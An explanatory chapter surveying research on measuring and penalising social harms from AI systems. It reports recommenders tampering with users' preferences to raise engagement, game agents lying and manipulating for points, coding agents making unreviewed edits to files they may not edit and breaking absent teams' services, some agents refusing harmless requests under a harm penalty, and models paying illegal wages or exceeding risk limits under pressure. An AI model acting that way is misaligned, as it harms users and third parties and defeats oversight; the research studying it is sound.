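A recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or products that someone sees next, can change what that person wants, whereas loan applicants want loans whatever a lending system decides. Suppose someone joins a video site to learn the guitar and a year later watches mostly political rants. They click more than ever, so by the site's figures they are satisfied. To capture this change, an impact measure would need a variable for the user's preferences, which nobody can observe directly. It would also need a way to judge the change when the user would have judged it differently a year earlier.

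### How changing users can pay

Designers usually reward recommenders for engagement, such as clicks or time spent. A system trained to maximise only immediate engagement does best by showing whatever the user is most likely to click now. A system trained to maximise engagement over a longer period can do better by giving up some clicks now if this makes the user easier to please later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. The system can do this without a variable for the user's opinions, because it can learn from click histories which sequences of recommendations lead to more engagement.

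An invented example shows the arithmetic. A left-leaning user clicks 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Over 30 recommendations, showing only left-wing articles yields 12 clicks on average. Now assume that each right-wing article irritates the user enough to raise their click rate on left-wing articles by five percentage points, up to a limit of 75%. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones then yield

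7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks.

If the system had only five recommendations to make, it would do best to show only left-wing articles, because it would have too little time to recover the clicks it lost by showing others.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated something similar, with five kinds of user and a choice of left-wing, centrist or right-wing articles. Their learning algorithm used roughly the first quarter of its 30 recommendations to identify which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, and in the second half mostly articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It used the same strategy on kinds of user that were not in its training. The exception was the centrist user, who could not be polarised in the simulation and mostly received centrist articles.

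The experimenters built the polarising effect into the simulation, citing research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. The results therefore show that an algorithm can find and exploit such an effect, but they don't measure how strong it is on real platforms. A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the time and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as much reward. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the tampering strategy.

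Companies do reward recommender systems for long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest now uses in several parts of its service, including one for getting people to use the site beyond their established interests. In tests on real users, the rewards increased engagement and retention. This isn't evidence of tampering, since a user may have hoped to find a new hobby, but engagement figures alone aren't enough to distinguish tampering from helping users find new interests they welcome.

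### Estimating a preference shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, designed what amounts to an impact measure for preferences. They describe a user's preferences at step t by a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user chooses by another list, xₜ. The item's value to the user is uₜ · xₜ, which is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If someone's preferences are 0.8 for music and 0.2 for politics, a purely political video is worth 0.2 to them.

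The system records only which items it offered and which one the user chose. Choosing a political video is good evidence of an interest in politics if the other three options were music videos, but not if they were also political. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume a formula for how people choose, in which more appealing items are more likely to be chosen. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and the formula turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the choices users made.

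The same network can forecast the effects of a new recommender before anyone deploys it. The forecast starts from a user's estimated preferences and simulates the user's choice among items the new recommender offers. It then adds that choice to the history, estimates the preferences again and repeats. Averaging many such runs gives the expected shift in preferences. Since an earlier recommender may already have influenced the user, another network uses later choices to estimate the user's initial preferences.

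The penalty compares these predicted preferences with reference preferences, vₜ, which the designer considers safe:

D = Σₜ E[uₜ · xₜ − vₜ · xₜ]

If a video is worth 0.9 to the user now but would be worth 0.3 with the reference preferences, it adds 0.6 to D. Carroll and colleagues used two references: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts.

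In training, the recommender's reward was the sum of three scores for the chosen items: their value under the user's current preferences (r), under the initial ones (r₀) and under the natural ones (rₙ). This is the usual form of an impact measure, reward minus penalty, apart from a constant factor:

r − ⅓(r − r₀) − ⅓(r − rₙ) = ⅓(r + r₀ + rₙ).

The experiments used simulated users who all started with similar tastes. Some tastes made users more predictable, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table shows the total value of the items that users chose, judged by each set of preferences.

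| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty achieved the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty largely prevented this but also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a company might disagree.

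These figures come from a recommender trained on the simulated users. One trained only on the network's imitation of them did nearly as well. The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders than for training them. It estimated that the unpenalised long-term recommender would score 1.28 by users' initial preferences and 2.05 by their natural ones, when the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender as better, so a designer could use it to choose between the two but would underestimate the harm done by the unpenalised one. Real users would be harder to model, and nobody could check the estimates against their true preferences.

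The formula also misses some changes in preferences, because it evaluates only the items the user chooses. Suppose someone enjoys jazz and pop equally, and loses their taste for jazz because the recommender never offers it. If they still enjoy pop as much as before, every song they choose has the same value under both sets of preferences, so D = 0. Comparing uₜ with vₜ directly would detect the loss.

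### Choosing the reference

If the reference is a user's initial preferences, any change in those preferences increases the penalty. A guitar student who discovers flamenco through the site would add to it, just as one who discovers conspiracy theories would. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody wants a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed, so they added the natural shifts.

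Ideally, "natural" would mean how someone's tastes would develop if they could see everything available and choose freely. Random recommendations are a rough substitute, and they aren't neutral. If half the videos on a site promote miracle diets, half of a random feed will too, and an interest in miracle diets will count as natural. In the simulation, random recommendations moved users in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders, so part of the measured difference came from the influence of the random recommendations.

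Offering no recommendations may be impossible. A site with a million videos has to show them in some order, and putting the newest first favours whoever posts most often. If the site closed, its users would go to other sites with recommenders of their own. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, assume a "do nothing" policy in their analysis but recognise that it is hard to define in practice. They advise more caution in settings where it is especially hard to define, which is sensible but doesn't provide a way to calculate the penalty.

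Even a perfect forecast of someone's life without the system would not show which changes are bad. A person who learns how farmers raise pigs may stop wanting bacon. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes learning more about what one wanted all along from an actual change in values, which can come from drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience. An assistant could handle the first kind by aiming at the person's informed preferences, but for the second kind somebody has to decide which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that some apparent changes in people's moral choices are just inconsistency. Giving more weight to recent choices makes sense if someone has reconsidered, but not if their answers vary at random.

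One possible test is whether people want the change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible change from manipulation and draws attention to preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes and would welcome a system that helped. But a system that can change people's preferences may also be able to change which preferences they want to have.

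### Whose preferences should judge

In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 under Bob's original preferences, and each later one scores +100 under his new preferences. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur has a positive total by the third exposure, so it will convert him if its horizon is long enough.

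The paper compares eight rules for deciding which preferences count. The table shows five of them.

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system can gain by converting Bob |
| The person's at the end | The system can gain by converting Bob even in a single step |
| The person's at the start | The system may keep people from changing their minds |
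| Those the person would have had without the system | The system gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| All that the person could come to have | The system may be unable to do anything |

The last rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as doing nothing. It is the safest of the five, but Bob's two versions want opposite things, so the rule allows only doing nothing.

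Serving people's initial preferences can also harm them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems desirable. If the example used exercise classes instead of conspiracy theories, Bob might dread them until he had been to one and then love them. With the same scores, every rule in the table would give the same result, although most people would judge the two cases differently. As with attainable utility, no formula for the size of a change can distinguish them without a value judgement, in this case about whether to trust Bob's preferences from before the change or after it.

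### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid making that judgement. They call a part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. Preferences are a typical example. Their method removes the system's incentive to change preferences, rather than measuring how much it changes them.

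A recommendation can lead to reward by two routes:

- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → changed preferences → later clicks → reward

During training, the method removes the first arrow of the second route. It calculates later clicks using the preferences the user would have had after some default action, so the system gets no credit for changing those preferences. In the example of the left-leaning user, the calculation would keep the click rate on left-wing articles at 40%. Starting with seven right-wing articles would then yield 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.4 = 9.9 clicks, fewer than the 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout.

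Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns one point and a short path earns ten, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent trained with the new method evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short path because the way is clear. Unlike an impact measure, the method does not penalize the push itself.

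An agent with no reason to cause harm can still cause it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. In their recommender simulation, users' preferences were not stable in this sense. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and an accurate recommender kept showing them the topics they already liked. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. On a real site, the articles that most interest someone today might also radicalise them, and a recommender could show those articles only because they interest that person.

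The method also requires the designer to specify how preferences would have developed by default. The simplest choice is to assume they would have stayed the same. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a system would then serve someone who develops an interest in politics on their own poorly, because its model of them would be outdated. Updating the model would fix this, but the designer would have to separate the changes the system caused from those it didn't, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues faced in 2022.

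### Evidence from chat assistants

Chat assistants can influence what people want. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for the risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, the risk to beliefs was severe if Claude had confirmed a delusion, and the risk to value judgements was severe if the user systematically left moral judgement to Claude. The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them.

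| What the conversation might distort | Severe risk | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. The ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

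These rates mostly describe opportunities for influence rather than changes in people. Someone can ask Claude whether their partner is selfish and then ignore the answer. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they didn't know what a user valued before or after it. They detected no changes in value judgements, but they don't find this reassuring because their method depended on users recognising the harm and mentioning it in the same conversation. A user whose values had changed might, like the converted Bob, see no harm to report.

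Users' ratings are also a poor warning of such harms. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they appeared to regret. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward for training assistants. On 360 prompts designed to provoke risky answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially raise or lower the risk, so training on that reward would not have corrected the problem.

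Experiments can measure changes in values more directly by questioning people before and after a conversation. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a control group with people in conditions meant to make their moral judgements stricter or more lenient. It tracked their ratings of immorality and punishment at three points and found that the changes lasted.

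*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) studied more ordinary conversations. It randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss someone's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing advice, or to read a fixed AI-written answer. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Because the comparison group also read AI advice, the difference between the groups measures only the effect of talking to the assistant. To measure the whole effect of its advice, the experimenters would have needed another group that wrote without AI help.

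## The MACHIAVELLI text games: penalties on labelled social harms

Researchers can't directly observe how a chat user's values have changed, but in a text game they can label each scene in advance to show whether the player lied, treated someone unfairly or made another character worse off. Pan and colleagues did this in 2023 for MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The player is an AI agent that reads part of a story, chooses one of a few actions and reads what happens next. The labels make social harms part of the environment, so a penalty can count them directly.

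### The games and their labels

The games contain 572,322 scenes, according to *BELLS* (2024), which used them to test software that monitors AI systems. An agent earns points for achievements, and some achievements require wrongdoing. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, describe a scene in which a villain called Renfrew is holding the player at gunpoint when an ally distracts him. The player can shoot him, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. One achievement is to eliminate Renfrew, so an agent that maximizes only points has a reason to shoot. Another achievement requires the player to be very mean to a child.

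The labels cover 13 categories of moral violation, including a catch-all for other wrongdoing. Further labels record the player's power, which combines physical impact, money, social influence and influence over other people's wellbeing. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the definitions. The table compares each social harm discussed so far with the nearest category.

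| Harm | Nearest label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Deception, including white lies and lies by omission | Misinforming someone by honest mistake |
| Lost privacy | Spying or eavesdropping | Repeating a secret that someone shared willingly |
| Damaged reputation | Non-physical harm, such as emotional bullying | Reputation has no label of its own |
| Discrimination | Unfairness, including preferential treatment | A bias that shows only across many scenes |
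| Altered preferences | Manipulation, meaning control or coercion for personal gain | Gradual influence without coercion |

The benchmark also counts the scenes in which the agent lowers other characters' wellbeing:

disutility = Σₜ 1[uₜ < 0]

Here uₜ is the agent's effect on others in scene t, and 1[ ] equals 1 when the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. An insult therefore adds as much as a betrayal that ruins someone's life.

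Pan and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4, to write the labels, and reported that it did this better than human annotators. This is plausible for GPT-4's labelling in general. He, Huang and Rohatgi (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had it classify fragments of sentences from scientific papers. It was right 83.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the best method of combining the answers of paid online workers. But people can agree more easily on whether a sentence reports a finding than on whether a remark is manipulative. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tested an automatic detector of misbehaviour on the games, concluded that two things limited the detector's accuracy, the quality of the labels and its sensitivity to the order of the options.

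### Subtracting predicted harm

Agents trained only to collect points were the most successful at the games and also behaved worst, as the survey *AI Deception* (2023) notes. To restrain them, Pan and colleagues added what they called an artificial conscience. The agent first estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in scene s. A separate language model then gives the action a harm score f(s, a). If the score is above a threshold γ, the method subtracts a fixed amount λ:

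Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · 1[f(s, a) > γ]

Suppose a lie is worth 10 points to the agent and the truth is worth 7. With λ = 2 the lie is worth 8, so the agent lies, but with λ = 4 it is worth 6, so the agent tells the truth. The full method uses separate thresholds and weights for immorality, power and harm to others' wellbeing, but within each category every action above the threshold loses the same amount, however bad it is. The formula also has no baseline, because it penalizes a kind of action instead of a difference between two outcomes.

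The immorality score came from a model trained on everyday situations that people had judged by intuition. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that, in the original experiment, agents with the conscience behaved better in ten of the 13 categories but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that the training examples didn't clearly mark white lies and omissions as wrong. If so, the penalty missed lies because of gaps in the model's training data, even though the games had their own label for lying.

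Mujtaba and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten games and compared the penalty with a newer method, which leaves the trained agent unchanged and adjusts its choices during play:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_points(a) + α · P_label(a)

P_points favours actions that earn points, P_label favours actions that a classifier labels as free of a particular harm, and α sets the balance between them. In the table, 100 is the harm done by an agent that acts at random. For the newer method, the figures for deception, unfairness and manipulation each come from an agent steered away from that one harm. The other figures are either averages over several such agents or come from agents steered away from the measure being reported.

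| Measure | Points only | With penalty | Steered, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available points | 29.7% | 27.7% | 15.6% |
| All violations | 162 | 106 | 100 |
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 79 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 121 | 100 |
| Manipulation | 167 | 105 | 84 |
| Scenes that lower others' wellbeing | 177 | 106 | 102 |
| Power | 164 | 106 | 96 |

The penalty reduced violations by about a third and lowered the agent's points by only about 7%. That is a good trade-off, but the agent still committed slightly more violations than a random agent, which earned 12.0% of the available points. The penalty therefore mostly removed the extra harm that came from pursuing points. Steering reduced the targeted harms further but lowered the agent's points by almost half.

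Deception fell in this experiment, although it had risen in the original one. The results varied widely between games. For the agent with no penalty, the standard deviation of the deception score was 139, about as large as the average, so a few games can change the average considerably.

Suppressing one harm can also encourage another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that deception and spying tended to increase when killing and physical harm decreased, probably because the games often offer lying as a milder alternative to violence. An impact measure that covered only physical damage could therefore make an agent more deceptive.

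Unfairness was the hardest harm to detect. Its classifier found two thirds of the unfair actions, but the published scores imply that only about one in 75 of the actions it flagged was unfair. By the same measure, about 29% of the flags for deception and 45% of those for physical harm were correct. The training games contained few examples of unfairness, so the poor result may be due more to this shortage than to the difficulty of recognising unfair treatment.

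### Language models as players and overseers

Language models can play the games without training on them, and a designer can tell them to behave well. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that this made a GPT-4 agent behave better in every category except deception, where it was marginally worse. The best-behaved agent also had instructions not to care about achievements. With the much smaller Llama 2 7B, Mujtaba and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced total violations from 104 to 97 on the same scale but left deception at about 108.

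*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* returns to a formula very close to attainable utility preservation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game while five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each possible action from 0 to 10 for harm prevention, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the rating from overseer i and a₀ is the action with the fewest violations. These ratings replace the agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals, so the penalty can respond to a lie that leaves all the agent's abilities unchanged.

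In one game, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% without the penalty and 12.7% with a target of 15%, and the reward hardly changed. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2% and the average reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5. Always choosing the safest action earned 35.0. Counting only avoidable violations matters because, as *BELLS* points out, some games offer few harmless options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also identified the violations, using MACHIAVELLI's categories, so the experiment doesn't test whether the overseers noticed harms outside those categories.

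The absolute value also causes the familiar problem of penalising improvements as much as harms. Suppose the safest action is to say nothing, which the honesty overseer rates 6. A full confession rated 10 and a lie rated 2 both differ from it by 4, so they add the same amount to the penalty. Counting only ratings below the baseline would fix this example, because a lower honesty rating is already a judgement that something got worse.

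### Favours that harm an absent team

Researchers can define harms in advance for working agents as well as for fictional text games. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, two agents work on separate tasks in the same codebase. The first needs a change to a file that only the second may edit. A reviewer normally handles such requests but is unavailable, so the second agent can do the first a favour by making the change without review. In the trap tasks, the obvious change breaks a service that belongs to an absent team, while a more careful change does no damage.

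One agent needed to load 1,000 records at a time when the shared limit was 100. Raising the limit for everyone would have broken another team's service. Creating a separate limit for the one program that needed it was safe.

The experimenters had written tests for the absent teams' services. They counted a favour as harmful if a test failed afterwards and passed again once they undid the favour. This compares the outcome with a baseline in which the favour never happened. Agents earned ten points for each test of their own work that passed. With the penalty, they also lost ten points for each failed test of an absent team's service.

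The penalty reduced the share of favours granted, but the numbers of tasks are a better measure of whether it made agents less helpful. Each condition had 200 trap tasks, all using GPT-6 Luna.

| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report of what broke and who changed it | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Report that also identified the exact cause | 174 | 36 | 138 |

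The penalty halved the number of harmful favours and increased the number of safe ones. It also made agents refuse some harmless requests. In one case, an agent endorsed a safe change to how long a program kept its logs but wouldn't make it. The reports prevented about as much harm with no loss of points, and they led to more safe help. Agents in the penalty condition also received information about the harm after each task, so the penalty may not have caused the whole improvement.

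All of this depended on tests written for the absent teams. *The Helpful Agent Problem* acknowledges that a real system may lack a complete list of everyone its actions affect, or tests that fully reflect their interests.

### Market harms

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) places agents in simulated jobs such as managing investments, setting wages and pricing deliveries. The benchmark's 828 cases cover rule-breaking, deception, discrimination and privacy. It scores agents without penalising them, but a penalty could be based on its definitions.

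Many of the definitions are numbers adapted from laws and regulations. The minimum monthly wage, for instance, is 2,320 yuan, and any lower offer counts as one violation, whether it is 2,180 or 1,000. A designer could instead use

λ · max(2,320 − wage, 0),

which would penalise the offer of 2,180 for a shortfall of 140. This measures harm as falling below a default, as in the bank example, with the law setting the default. For discrimination, the benchmark compares offers to candidates who differ only in a protected characteristic such as gender. For privacy, the designers specified which client data the agent was allowed to use.

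One kind of rule-breaking in the benchmark is collusion, where a competitor's price has drifted above fair value and the agent can follow it up or set its own price. When nobody suggested following, seven of the eight models never did, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B did in 25% of cases. When the user asked the agent to follow, the rate ranged from 0% to 75%.

Overall violation rates ranged from 8.5% to 40.6%. No model exceeded a limit on risky investments when a user explicitly asked it to, but GPT-5.4-mini exceeded the limit 92% of the time when given only a target for returns. A filter for harmful requests would not have flagged that instruction, while a penalty on the size of the investment would have applied whatever the user had said.

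Ling and colleagues also increased the pressure over time, lowering the wage target in a 30-period simulation until it was below the legal minimum. Five of the eight models then paid illegal wages at least some of the time, but none did when the target stayed at its starting level. A penalty that is strong enough at first might therefore be too weak once the target drops.

Where no number was available, another language model judged the violation. In a sample of 92 decisions, the benchmark's verdicts matched people's 89.1% of the time, but only 77.1% of the time on whether a report had played down bad news, which the judging model tended to miss.

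### Harms that nobody listed

Penalising labelled harms gives up the main attraction of impact measures, which is that nobody has to list the harms in advance. If Pan and colleagues had forgotten to label spying, a penalty based on their labels would not have penalised an agent for eavesdropping. Likewise, an agent in the code experiment could break a service without losing points if nobody had written a test for it.

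A rule about the agent's own behaviour can avoid the need for a list of harms. *The Helpful Agent Problem* tested an instruction to edit only what the agent's own task required. Agents stopped doing favours altogether, including those that would have caused unforeseen harm, but the agents that needed help completed none of their tasks. The rule resembles the check for unauthorised writes in office tasks, and like a very strong impact penalty, it prevents useful changes along with harmful ones.

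Defenders of labelled penalties can reply that a language model can recognise far more norms than anyone could write down. MACHIAVELLI already relies on this to some extent. Its "other" category covers any wrongdoing that the remaining 12 leave out, so the labelling model had to identify these cases from general knowledge. A similar overseer could flag an agent that repeated a friend's secret, even if nobody had thought to mention secrets.

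*Just Ask Jev* offers some support. Its detector compared two options by asking how bad each one was. A general question about wrongdoing worked as well as a more specific one for violations in all 13 categories together, but for gaining power the specific question scored 0.095 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gaining power is often not wrong by everyday standards, so a general sense of right and wrong is a poor way to detect it. The same may be true of other harms that look innocent one action at a time, such as gradually changing what somebody wants.

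A direct test would be to hide several categories of harm from the people building the penalty, then measure whether those harms also fell. The steering experiment comes close, because each agent avoided only one category. When the classifier had complete control, total violations averaged 95, compared with 100 for random choice, so avoiding one harm did little to prevent the rest. But these were small classifiers trained on single categories. A large language model told to avoid wrongdoing in general might do much better.

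A model could use general knowledge of norms to label a harm, but it would still need a record of the relevant facts. The games are unusually helpful here because the story often describes how other characters feel and what happens to them. An office assistant's records might contain the false rumour it sent to a manager but nothing to show that the rumour was false or that a colleague lost a promotion. Even with a full transcript, the models that graded secrets and social rules in simulated conversations often disagreed with people.

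### Which harms belong to safety

Researchers also disagree about how many of these harms safety methods should cover. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with damage to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) would add psychological harm, defined as emotional or mental suffering or distress, but would leave out systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination and the erosion of democratic norms.

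Their main reason is practical. Safety engineers have to identify a risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so tests of a system's outputs can't reveal them. Fearnley and colleagues also worry that "safety" will come to mean the absence of anything undesirable. They quote a journalist who compares this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well.

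They argue that psychological harm fits existing methods, and illustrate this with a bow-tie diagram, which places an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For a chatbot that produces abusive messages, one cause is poor monitoring and one consequence is distress. Engineers then add measures to prevent the event, such as testing with hostile prompts, and to limit the damage, such as restricting how much a person can use the chatbot. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 provides a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological".

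This proposal would cover a cruel message but not several of the harms in earlier sections. A patient who never learns that an agent read her address feels no distress, and neither does an applicant who never discovers that a bank refused her because of her ethnic group. Fearnley and colleagues assign social, moral and political harms to "ethical AI" instead of "safe AI", without denying that they matter. That distinction doesn't help much in designing a penalty, because the lending system needs an objective whichever field is responsible for it.

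In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) start from a similar observation about existing methods. They collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. More than half of the measures assessed the model and 42.6% assessed its output, with some overlap. Few captured how the parts of a system interact, and most measures of a full system concerned energy use or emissions. Only 26.9% came with a stated criterion for interpreting the result, and Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. They want better measures of whole systems, whereas Fearnley and colleagues would narrow the task.

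The review covers papers found by early 2024, so it shows what researchers had measured by then, not what they could measure. The lending simulations, for example, estimated a policy's effect on a whole group's average credit score, a systemic effect small enough to quantify. Nobody has a comparable model of how a chatbot affects a country's democratic norms, so Fearnley and colleagues' caution is justified for harms on that scale. A better boundary would be whether someone can observe the harm and estimate what would have happened without the system, rather than whether it affects one person or many.
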